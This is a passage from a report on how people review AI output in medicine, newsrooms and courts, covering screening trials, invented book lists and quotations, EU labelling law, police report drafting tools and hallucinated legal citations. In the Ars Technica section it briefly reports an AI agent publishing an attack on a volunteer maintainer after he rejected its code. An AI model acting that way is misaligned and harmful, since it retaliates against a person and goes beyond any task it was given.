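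The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 and 93 cases. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. It narrowly succeeded, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer cases to 18% more. Because that interval includes an increase, the headline claim that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% is too strong.

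In the trial, screening with AI found 80.5% of breast cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, and AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

| Trial | Average accuracy | Harm | Catching of AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
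| Wu and colleagues | Yes, weighted by severity | Potential harm, as rated by experts | Not measured |
| Everett and colleagues | Yes | Not measured, though some scores fell after advice | Not measured |
| Gommers and colleagues | Yes | Interval cancers in real patients | Not measured |

For a health service, the third trial is the most convincing because it tested the whole arrangement on patients. If the arrangement works, the service may not need to know how often radiologists overruled the software. It would need that figure if it changed the software, the staff or the number of readers, because the trial's average would then no longer apply.

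*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews that pool many smaller studies of doctors working with language models. Doctors with AI did better on average than those without on several measures of diagnosis, but results varied widely and unfavourable studies may have gone unpublished.

### Loss of skill

An hour-long trial can't show how months of working with AI affect reviewers. They may lose the skill they need to notice its errors, and c in the review formula would then fall even if the software stayed the same.

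Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found a possible loss of skill among doctors performing colonoscopies, in which a camera searches the bowel for growths. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Sánchez reports that the researchers compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

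The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but the study was observational and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused it. Patients examined without the software may have been at lower risk than earlier patients, or the season may have affected who came. The drop remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only account for what the researchers recorded.

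Even if the drop was real, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to a program alerting them, rather than because they had lost a skill. In that case, a reminder or a week without the program might restore their performance. Three months of follow-up can't separate the two explanations. Sánchez, whose search ran until August 2026, found no second study that measured the effect directly.

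Practice with AI could also build skill. In two field experiments on diagnosing lung cancer, AI input during training or earlier practice could improve the accuracy of diagnoses that people later made alone. The effect may depend on whether people form their own view and learn from comparing it with the AI's, or simply wait for the AI to mark the image. A hospital could measure the effect on its own staff by having them read a few cases without AI each month and tracking the results.

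### Reading some images without a doctor

If review takes so much time and catches errors so unevenly, a hospital might let software handle some images alone. Doctors already accept this for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes of a system that detects the disease without a specialist checking its results. The system found 87.2% of cases, correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, and met the targets agreed with the FDA. For chest X-rays, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained EU certification in 2022 for software that reports some normal images on its own.

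Suppose software clears 4,000 of a hospital's 10,000 X-rays as normal, and four of those contain an important finding. Radiologists would need about 178 hours to read the 4,000 at Northwestern's average of 160 seconds each. If they caught half of the missed findings, they would help two patients. If they also reported something abnormal in 0.5% of the normal images, they would cause 20 false alarms. They might do more good by spending those hours on the other 6,000 images, where abnormalities are more common and people are therefore less likely to overlook them.

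*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, described a randomised study of 227 radiologists. AI assistance did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave the AI's advice too little weight, and uncertain advice made them less accurate. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases in which it is confident and doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

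This plan depends on the software being right when it is confident. The eye system looks for one disease, but a chest X-ray can show dozens of different problems, including some that nobody was looking for. Lotfinia and colleagues found that a model's confidence is a poor sign that it has used the relevant part of the image. If a model confidently clears an X-ray with a tumour, no later step will catch the error until the patient has symptoms or another scan.

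Case-by-case review would not replace systematic testing, even if every hospital kept it. Defenders of universal review also argue that a radiologist who reads everything can notice when software starts to fail, but the history of the Epic Sepsis Model makes this less certain. Hundreds of American hospitals used the program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez summarises an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen those alerts one patient at a time, and nobody had recognised how poor the program was overall.

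A doctor who reviews an AI output can face blame for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice. In England, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to an opinion article cited by Sánchez. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. When software clears an image without a doctor's review, the hospital and the manufacturer would have to agree in advance who is responsible for a missed tumour.

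In the MASAI trial, AI software reduced the number of radiologists reading each mammogram from two to one for most women. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial supports using fewer readers but can't show what would have happened with none.

A hospital that goes further would have to keep checking a random sample of the images its software clears. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared images contains an important finding, radiologists would have to read about 3,000 of them without finding any. That would take 133 hours, most of the time the hospital saved by not reading the 4,000. Several hospitals using the same software could share the work if their scanners and patients are similar enough for one hospital's results to apply to another.

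## Review of AI output in newsrooms

Newsrooms had layers of review long before they had AI. Reporters check their notes, editors question reporters, and some publications employ fact-checkers who call sources back. These checks work best when the person responsible for a sentence knows where its content came from. If a model wrote the sentence, that person may not know.

### From recording to correction

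For example, a reporter records an interview with the head of the local hospital, who says that the maternity ward will not close before spring. A speech model transcribes the recording, and a language model condenses the transcript into a draft. The reporter revises the draft and sends it to an editor. A copy editor may read it too. If someone complains after publication, the newspaper decides whether to correct the article.

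| Stage | Check that existed before AI | Check that AI makes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Compare important quotations with notes or the recording | Listen for words that nobody said and words that are missing |
| Summary | The reporter, who was there, decides what mattered | Compare the summary with the transcript for reversed meanings and omissions |
| Draft | The editor asks the reporter how she knows each claim | Trace each claim to a source that the reporter has opened herself |
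| Fact-check | Confirm names, dates and figures, and call people back | Confirm that the books, studies and experts in the draft exist |
| Edit | Read for sense, fairness and legal risk | Check again if AI rewords anything after approval |
| Publication | Check the headline, captions and credits | Decide whether the story needs an AI label |
| Correction | Correct the article and add a note | Correct any summary, translation or audio version that AI made from it |

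Some of the checks in the last column aren't strictly new. Human reporters have invented sources too, but rarely by accident.

AI weakens the editor's question "How do you know?" more than any other old check. A reporter who wrote the paragraph from her own notes can answer it. If a model wrote the paragraph and she answers from the model's summary, she will repeat any error the two share. In the maternity story, the summary turns "not before spring" into a closure in spring. The reporter heard the original answer, so she is the most likely to notice the change if she compares the draft with the recording before she passes it on.

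Corrections also take more work. If the newspaper fixes the closing date an hour after publication, the newsletter, the translation and the bullet points that software generated from the first version may still have the wrong date. Somebody has to know about these copies to correct them too.

### Two failures and the checks that were missing

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times ran a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books. Ten of them did not exist, though the list attributed them to real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. A freelancer for King Features, the syndication company that supplied the supplement, had compiled the list with AI and had not checked it. The Sun-Times's own editors did not review the supplement before it ran, and the Philadelphia Inquirer also published the list.

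Nobody had checked that the books existed. The freelancer, the syndicator and the newspaper could each have done so without any expertise by searching a library catalogue. At half a minute per title, the whole list would have taken less than eight minutes. Because the newspaper bought finished pages, its editors were not part of the process, and the quality of their review made no difference.

The second failure happened at Ars Technica, a technology site whose staff know AI well. In February 2026, the site retracted an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library. An AI agent had published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The retracted article attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written or spoken. The reporter said he had used AI tools to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog and had not noticed that he ended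 up with paraphrases.

In this case, nobody checked the quotations against Shambaugh's original post. The post was a public web page, so anyone could have searched it for each quotation in seconds, which is far easier than finding a remark in an hour of audio. To an editor who read only the article, the quotations would have suited the story and sounded like something Shambaugh might say. Ars Technica already had the right policy, which prohibited unlabelled AI-generated material, but it needed this check to enforce it.

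Both errors became public because they were easy to prove. Readers could look for the books, and Shambaugh knew what he had said. A less obvious error, such as a summary that slightly misstates a council's budget, could stay online for years.

### How often AI misreports the news

The largest international test of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs. Professional journalists then evaluated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

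AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that a study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers. In 31%, the sources were missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. Those two figures add up to 51%, so at least 6% of the answers had both kinds of problem.

Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged roughly 35%. The overall figure therefore depends a good deal on which assistants the broadcasters chose. The EBU found improvements since an earlier BBC study, but cautions that its own results, which come from many broadcasters, can't be compared directly with that study's.

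The journalists in the study graded unedited answers, as an ordinary user would have received them. A newsroom cannot assume that 45% of its own drafts will be faulty, because the task may be different. An assistant answering an open question has to find its sources, whereas a model condensing a reporter's transcript already has its source and is more likely to fail by omitting or distorting something.

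The EBU was still citing these figures at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Other organisations have since run their own tests, with different questions and very different results.

The startup Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that almost 36% of the answers about elections, and nearly 52% of Grok's, contained a factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with an AI model it had built with advice from experts, so some of the errors it counted may be the grader's mistakes. It also found that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors,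 which would matter to any editor if it holds up. The dermatologists who used CORA had similar trouble with convincing citations.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is more encouraging. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot pointed out the false premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They did better than traditional search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

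| Test | What it asked | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Questions about current affairs | Journalists | 45% of answers had a significant problem |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Questions about elections, among other topics | An AI model | Almost 36% of election answers had a factual error |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | Questions with a false premise | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact-checks | About 75% of chatbot answers debunked it |

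These results don't show a trend, because the tests measured different things. A chatbot could recognise a famous piece of propaganda and still get the date of a local election wrong.

### The missing figure for editors

None of these tests measured what share of errors editors catch. Doing so would require giving editors AI drafts with known errors and realistic deadlines. Without that figure, a newspaper can truthfully promise that an editor checks every AI draft, but it can't say how much protection the check provides.

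Experiments with doctors are a poor substitute for evidence from newsrooms. A radiologist has the image on screen, while an editor often works without the recording. But an editor can phone a source, for example to ask a hospital when a ward will close, and this is a better check than any available in most of those experiments.

Counting published corrections won't provide the missing figure either. Two corrections a month could mean that two errors got past the editors, or that 50 did and readers reported only two of them. As with doctors' visit notes, someone would have to compare a sample of drafts and published versions with the original material.

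### Article 50(4) of the AI Act

A newsroom's summariser is not a high-risk system, but EU law still covers its output. Article 50(4) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and was not part of this summer's postponement. It places two duties on deployers, one for deepfakes and one for text.

A deployer that publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose the use of AI. Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt.

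The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, health, the environment and cultural developments that people may debate. A published AI summary of a reporter's article about a town council's decision needs a label if nobody has reviewed the summary. A chatbot summary shown only to the person who asked for it needs no label, because it has not been published.

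The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But national authorities will use them, and breaching Article 50 carries the same maximum fine as breaching the high-risk duties, as Mondaq notes.

#### Images, audio and video

The exception for reviewed material in Article 50(4) covers only text, so it does not apply to deepfakes. A deepfake is an AI-generated or manipulated image, audio recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The deployer must disclose a deepfake even if editors have reviewed it.

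The Commission gives the example of a newspaper podcast that uses cloned voices of its regular presenters and a guest to discuss the news. Even if an editor has confirmed that every sentence is true, listeners would still believe they were hearing a real conversation. Reducing background noise in a genuine radio interview does not create a deepfake if the words and the way the person speaks stay the same. In news photographs, colour correction is usually harmless, but substantial AI changes to the background can mislead viewers about what happened.

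Satire and fiction may use a less intrusive form of disclosure, but news reporting can't. If a video is both creative and informative, the ordinary labelling duty applies. Viewers must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, so a machine-readable mark in the file is not enough.

A multimodal story can therefore need a label for one part and not for another. If the editor fully reviews an AI-written article about the maternity ward and illustrates it with a realistic AI image of an empty delivery room, the text needs no label but the image probably does. A cartoon of the same room probably wouldn't need one.

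#### What counts as review

The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority, in practice, to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check, a quick approval, a second AI system or simply having a policy is not enough. By this standard, an editor who read the maternity story only for grammar would not have reviewed it.

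A publisher also loses the exception if AI makes a substantive change to the text after an editor has signed it off. This rule applies to the headlines, summaries and translations that many publishing systems can generate at the end of the process, so an editor has to review those as well or the publisher has to label them.

The publisher must make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them, but it can name a company or a function rather than an individual. The guidelines also specify that a journalist who uses AI on an employer's instructions is not a separate deployer, so the publisher, not the night editor, would be fined for a missing label. This corrects the simpler rule in an earlier EBU handbook, *Handbook on the legal and ethical obligations to developers and deployers* (Wistehube, Lavoir and colleagues, 2025), that anyone using an AI system for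 their job was a deployer.

#### What counts as proof

The guidelines do not prescribe any particular document. The law firm William Fry concludes that publishers will need documented editorial workflows that name who is responsible, which is sensible advice. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards. Other publishers can sign a voluntary code of practice, under which they describe their review arrangements and name whoever is responsible, but do not have to document the review of each text.

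There is a good reason for this restraint, because a regulator with access to detailed editing records could learn about a newspaper's confidential sources and internal arguments. But the definition of review is strict, and there can be very little evidence that it was met. If an authority asks whether anyone checked the facts in a particular article, the publisher might have only its general policy and the editor's word. The guidelines exclude the "mere existence" of a policy as evidence of review.

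Material from outside suppliers is another weak point. A publisher is still the deployer when freelancers use AI on its behalf and under its control, but a company that only distributes other people's AI content is not. If a European newspaper bought a supplement like the one in the Sun-Times, the labelling duty might fall on the syndicator. The duty might not apply at all, because it is doubtful that a list of holiday novels concerns a matter of public interest. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, advises companies to review their contracts with agencies, journalists and distributors so that whoever makes the decisions is responsible for labelling. A newspaper could use the same contracts to require fact-checking, which the labelling duty does not require.

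### Review as a term of employment

Journalists at Politico enforced human oversight of AI through their union contract. The PEN Guild, which represents staff at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, had a contract that required the company to give notice before introducing AI that would significantly affect their work, and to have human oversight when AI assisted with newsgathering.

The union took Politico to arbitration over two AI products. The first published live summaries during the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024. The second let paying subscribers generate reports from Politico's journalism. In November 2025, the arbitrator found that Politico had violated the contract. The company had argued that the report tool was outside the newsroom's work, but the tool drew on the newsroom's journalism and carried the publication's name.

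Neither product included a review before readers saw the text. Review would slow live summaries, which are attractive because they are fast, and an editor may not be on duty when software writes a report on request. Politico could have delayed the summaries by a few minutes so an editor could read them. For the reports, it would have needed either a review queue or a much narrower tool.

The decision binds only the parties to one contract, and most journalists don't have such a clause. Still, it gave a right to newsroom staff and their union, who know whether a review takes place. A regulator might never learn that an editor had no time to read the summaries.

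A New York bill would apply a similar requirement to news organisations across the state. As introduced in February 2026, the New York FAIR News Act would require a human employee with editorial control to review AI-generated news before publication. News organisations would also have to show readers a disclaimer on content created substantially by generative AI and tell staff how their employer uses the technology.

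The EU's AI Act lets a publisher either review an AI-written article or label it, so a publisher that labels everything may legally skip the review. The New York bill, as introduced, requires both. That offers readers more protection, but it also makes the state a judge of editorial procedure. In 1974, the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised, partly because it intruded on the work of editors. A publisher could raise a similar objection to mandatory review.

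### What three newsrooms promise

News organisations also publish their own rules and notices. The Associated Press issued standards for generative AI in August 2023. The German tabloid Express publishes articles generated mostly by AI under a separate byline, Klara Indernach, whose initials match the German abbreviation for AI. The Filipino outlet Rappler lets readers create a summary of an article by clicking a button. *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*, an essay by Simon, includes the notices from Express and Rappler.

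| Newsroom | What a person must check | What the public rule or notice records |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | All output from generative AI, as unvetted source material | No record of individual checks |
| Express | The text, which the editorial team edits and checks | The use of AI and the name of the responsible editor |
| Rappler | No check before the reader sees the summary; the notice refers the reader to the full article | The use of AI and a warning about errors |

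The Associated Press's rule to treat AI output as an unvetted source is the most useful one for reporters, because they already know to confirm what such a source tells them elsewhere. A reporter following it would have caught the Ars Technica error by checking the quotations against the blog before printing them.

Of the three, only Express gives readers the name of a person who can answer for the text, but readers can't tell from the notice what that person compared the text with. Rappler openly discloses the lack of review, but a reader who wanted a summary is unlikely to read the full article to check it. None of the three public texts commits the newsroom to recording which facts an editor checked or what the editor checked them against, though the newsrooms' internal rules may go further.

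### Can review and labels restore trust?

Felix Simon, a researcher at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, doubts that either safeguard will do much to increase public trust. Labels can have an effect only if readers notice them, and it is unclear whether they should cover background tasks such as transcription. Readers may also take "made with AI" to mean "unreliable", which would reduce trust in accurate work, and may assume that unlabelled work is true.

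He doubts review for three reasons. First, tired journalists may approve whatever the system produces. Second, publishers adopt AI to produce more with less labour, and checking everything works against that. Third, readers can't be reassured by a check they don't know about or don't believe in. In a six-country survey by the Reuters Institute, only a third of people thought that journalists always or often check the output of generative AI.

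The best reply is that a review should be judged by the errors it catches, not by whether it increases trust. If an editor catches the false closing date, pregnant women in the town don't make plans around it, whether or not they know an editor checked the story. The cost argument is also weaker than it looks, because reviewing can take less time than writing. A reporter who checks the important quotations against a linked recording may finish well before one who transcribes the whole interview by hand. Simon himself calls human review necessary, and compares such safeguards to airbags, which are useful but can't make up for failing brakes.

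His argument about awareness is harder to answer, and Article 50(4) may make the problem worse. A publisher that properly reviews its AI-written text is allowed to leave out the label, so readers can't tell that AI wrote the article or that an editor checked it. A notice like the one in Express would disclose both, but if Simon is right that labels can backfire, a careful publisher would risk its readers' trust by adding one voluntarily.

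Even a carefully reviewed article can reach people as a chatbot summary that no editor has checked. A reader who asks a chatbot about the maternity ward, for example, gets a new summary of the newspaper's article. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, as cited by Advanced Television, found that 10% of respondents use AI chatbots for news and that trust in news overall has fallen to 37%, its lowest level since 2015.

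## Review of AI output in legal practice and courts

AI output in a court case can pass several reviewers before anyone loses money or freedom because of it. A lawyer signs a brief, an officer signs a report, a judge signs an order, and a court decides whether a jury may see a video. These reviewers check against different sources, and some reviewers' mistakes are much more likely to be noticed than others'.

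| Reviewer | What she must check | Where the source is | Who might catch an error next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer filing a brief | That the cited cases exist and support the argument | Legal databases open to both sides | The opponent and the judge |
| Officer signing a report | That the narrative matches the incident | Footage held by the police | A prosecutor or defence lawyer who watches the footage |
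| Judge signing an order | The facts, the quotations and the law | The case file and legal databases | The parties and an appeal court |
| Court admitting evidence | How the item was made and where it came from | The original file and the software, often in one party's hands | The opponent's expert |

### The lawyer's duty to verify

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings before generative AI existed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer's signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes her legal claims are supported by existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it, and her factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will. A judge can sanction a violation, but only as far as necessary to deter a repeat. The rule doesn't mention software, so a lawyer is still responsible for citing a case that a chatbot invented.

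The American Bar Association, the largest professional body for US lawyers, applied lawyers' professional duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses software to summarise a large set of contracts does not have to read them all if she has tested the software on a subset and found the summaries accurate. But before filing anything in court, she must review the output, including its citations, and correct any errors.

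A reviewer who checks 30 AI-generated contract summaries at random and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident only that fewer than one in ten of the rest are wrong. That may be enough for a first overview, but not for finding one dangerous clause in a thousand contracts.

England's High Court dealt with two cases together in its *Ayinde* judgment of June 2025. In one, a barrister's written argument against a London council cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a claim for about £90 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when somebody else did the research. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings or police referral. It also called on heads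 of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, because guidance alone had not worked.

Some courts now explicitly require lawyers to check the authorities they cite. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one US state's court rules under which filings must include verification that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate. A lawyer could comply and still mislead the court, because a real, correctly cited case may not support her argument.

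### Counting invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the opponent and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, largely because they had stood by the cases after the challenge.

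*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer Charlotin, collects decisions of this kind from around the world. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 1,545 by early June, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Vaquill, a legal software vendor, reports the latest figure, 2,184 cases on 10 October, of which 1,492 were in the United States. The three totals fit a steady rise of about five cases a day.

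A case normally gets onto the list only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. The list therefore omits invented cases that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them. It includes people who represented themselves, so it isn't a count of lawyers' failures. It also doesn't show how many filings were prepared with AI and contained no such error. The daily rise could therefore come from more use of AI, more careful judges, or more people telling Charlotin about cases.

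Each entry is an error that the filer missed and someone else caught, so the list records only failed reviews. Like a newspaper's published corrections, it can't be used to calculate the share of errors that reviewers catch, and it over-represents errors that are easy to prove. An opponent can quickly show that a cited case is missing from every database, but needs much longer to show that a brief misdescribes a real case.

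### How often research tools are wrong

Legal publishers responded to cases like *Mata* with tools that search a legal database and have a language model answer from the results. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools in 2024 on more than 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. Hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%, and a Westlaw tool had the highest. The publishers have since replaced these products, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

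A newer test had more favorable results, but it covered different tools. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published scores for ChatGPT and three legal research products on about 200 questions. Graders assessed accuracy, the quality of the sources and whether the answer was suitable to use. The four tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers who answered without AI scored 69%. Neither Westlaw nor its main rival Lexis took part, so the test can't show how much those two have improved since 2024.

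Both tests graded what the software wrote. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues came closer to measuring human review in a randomised trial, first released in 2025, in which law students completed six legal tasks. Compared with work done without AI, work done with o1-preview, a general OpenAI model, contained more invented material, and work done with Vincent AI, which answers from a legal database, contained about the same amount. The students could correct every draft, so the extra inventions are ones they failed to remove. But they did not risk losing a licence, as practising lawyers would, and the trial did not count the errors they removed.

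### Police reports and the missing draft

A police officer can check an AI-drafted report against her own memory, as a doctor can with a visit note. Other people have a harder time checking her work, because Axon's Draft One does not keep its original draft once she pastes the text into her department's records system and closes the window.

Axon designed its police report tool to delete evidence of when AI was used. EFF (2025) quotes an Axon product manager saying that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Axon makes a better argument in a statement printed in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, which is that officers have never had to keep their rough drafts and only the approved report has been open to disclosure. Another Axon manager compared the tool to a word processor.

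EFF objects that a word processor records one person's thinking, whereas an AI draft comes from a second party. This matters most under cross-examination. An officer can explain why she chose a phrase, but if the software wrote it, she can only explain why she left it in. Without the AI draft, she may not remember whether she or the software wrote it.

Axon's logs show that an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the draft contained. Police chiefs can also find it hard to list the reports drafted with AI. The department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not produce such a list. Palm Beach County's sheriff, who requires a disclosure line in each report, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months by searching for the words "draft one". Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have avoided the problem by refusing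 all police narratives written with AI.

### What California requires

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026 as Penal Code section 13663, requires police to keep the AI-generated draft of a report. Every police agency must have a policy requiring officers to name the AI program in reports written with AI and to include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." Officers must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.

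The agency must also keep the first draft, the text produced by AI alone, for as long as it keeps the official report. It must maintain an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage went into the report. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department policy, *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, closely repeats these requirements. EFF supported the law because it lets judges and defence lawyers compare the first draft with the official report. Before the law passed, EFF noted that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply.

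The law also protects officers. A draft does not count as an officer's statement, so a defence lawyer can't treat a corrected error as a change in the officer's story. Without this provision, officers might have had a reason not to correct drafts.

Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) lists the state's public defenders as the bill's sponsor and two sheriffs' offices as its opponents. It also notes that amendments narrowed the audit trail. The remaining version has some notable gaps:

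- It requires the agency to identify the footage, but not to keep the footage as long as the report. If other rules allow its deletion first, a later reader will have two texts and no way to tell which is right.
- It does not require a record of whether the officer replayed any footage or how long she spent on the draft.
- It covers software that drafts a report from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. An officer who types her notes into an ordinary chatbot may fall outside it.

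Even so, while the footage still exists, an auditor can now measure officers' catch rate in the same way as doctors' with visit notes.

### How accurate are the reports?

No such audit has come to light. The closest evidence is a study, described by the ACLU, in which 92 senior officers rated 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers had an average of 22 years' experience in approving reports. They could not tell which reports were drafted with AI, but they rated those reports lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. AI made no reliable difference to overall quality.

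These marks measure how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, not how well they matched the footage. The officers also rated each report on five qualities. Even if AI made no difference to any of them, there would be up to an 18% chance of at least one result as strong as the one for accuracy (p = 0.038). Another team should repeat the study before anyone relies on it. Time savings are also doubtful. Ian Adams, a criminologist who worked on this study, found none in an earlier trial, though he cautioned KQED that the earlier trial covered one agency at one point in time.

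Future tools may also use the video. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four experimental systems on 27 British body-camera recordings totalling 118 minutes. The best system got 5.7% of the words wrong in its transcripts, but 27.7% of the utterances were either missed or attributed to the wrong kind of speaker. Of the events it listed, such as searches and arrests, 13.6% had no support in the recording. The general-purpose models did worse, with up to 29.5% of events unsupported.

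An AI judge decided which events were supported, though it agreed with human annotators on 96 of the 100 they checked. Most of the recordings came from news outlets, so they contain more dramatic incidents than an ordinary shift. Reviewers should still worry that the transcripts are less accurate about who spoke than about what was said, since an officer skimming an almost perfect transcript could easily miss that it attributes a bystander's threat to the suspect.

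British police have seen similar errors in other documents. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes an AI-generated witness statement in which a woman had average height and brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. Hertfordshire police tried an AI tool that transcribed and summarised calls, then stopped using it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that officers are unlikely to remember enough of a conversation to correct such transcripts.

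### A judge with and without a risk score

In PNAS, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial involving judges and an older kind of software. At first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided whether to release arrested people on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. In a random selection of cases, the judge also saw a risk score and a recommendation based on it. The score uses facts such as age, current charge and criminal record to estimate whether someone will miss court or commit a new crime.

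It is hard to tell whether a bail decision was right, because if a person stays in jail, nobody learns what she would have done outside. Randomisation provides a way around this. Let N be the share of people who would have caused no trouble if released on a promise, and R the share whom the judge did release and who caused none. The share who needlessly faced cash bail is then

N − R

Nobody can observe N, but it should be about the same in both groups because people were assigned at random, so it cancels out when the groups are compared. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 700 in the group without scores are released and cause no trouble, compared with 690 in the group with scores. The scores then led to about ten more needless demands for bail, though nobody can identify the people affected. The same reasoning works for people whom the judge wrongly released.

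In the real data, showing the judge the recommendations did not measurably improve accuracy. Replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model gave worse results than the judge's own decisions, so the judge was a useful check on the software.

The trial had one judge in one county, and a small benefit could have gone undetected. It also counted decisions as right or wrong only by how people behaved after release, although a judge may have other reasons for a decision. If the judge learned the score's logic and applied it in cases without a score, the two groups would look more alike than they should. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that the method doesn't account for such changes. An earlier analysis of the trial looked for them and found none, but its test may have been too weak to detect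 them. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with this problem.

### Orders that judges had to withdraw

Generative AI has caused plainer failures. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. In a securities case, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion that contained invented quotations and misstated outcomes. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law with an order that named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

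Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October. In New Jersey, an intern had used ChatGPT, against the judge's policy, and in Mississippi, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both drafts went out before the usual checks were complete. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft, with printed copies of all cited cases attached.

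A judge can also adopt a lawyer's AI errors. In many American courts, the winning lawyer drafts the order for the judge to sign. In June 2025, an appeals court in Georgia threw out a divorce order because the trial judge had signed a draft that relied on nonexistent cases. The opposing lawyer had pointed out the problem only on appeal.

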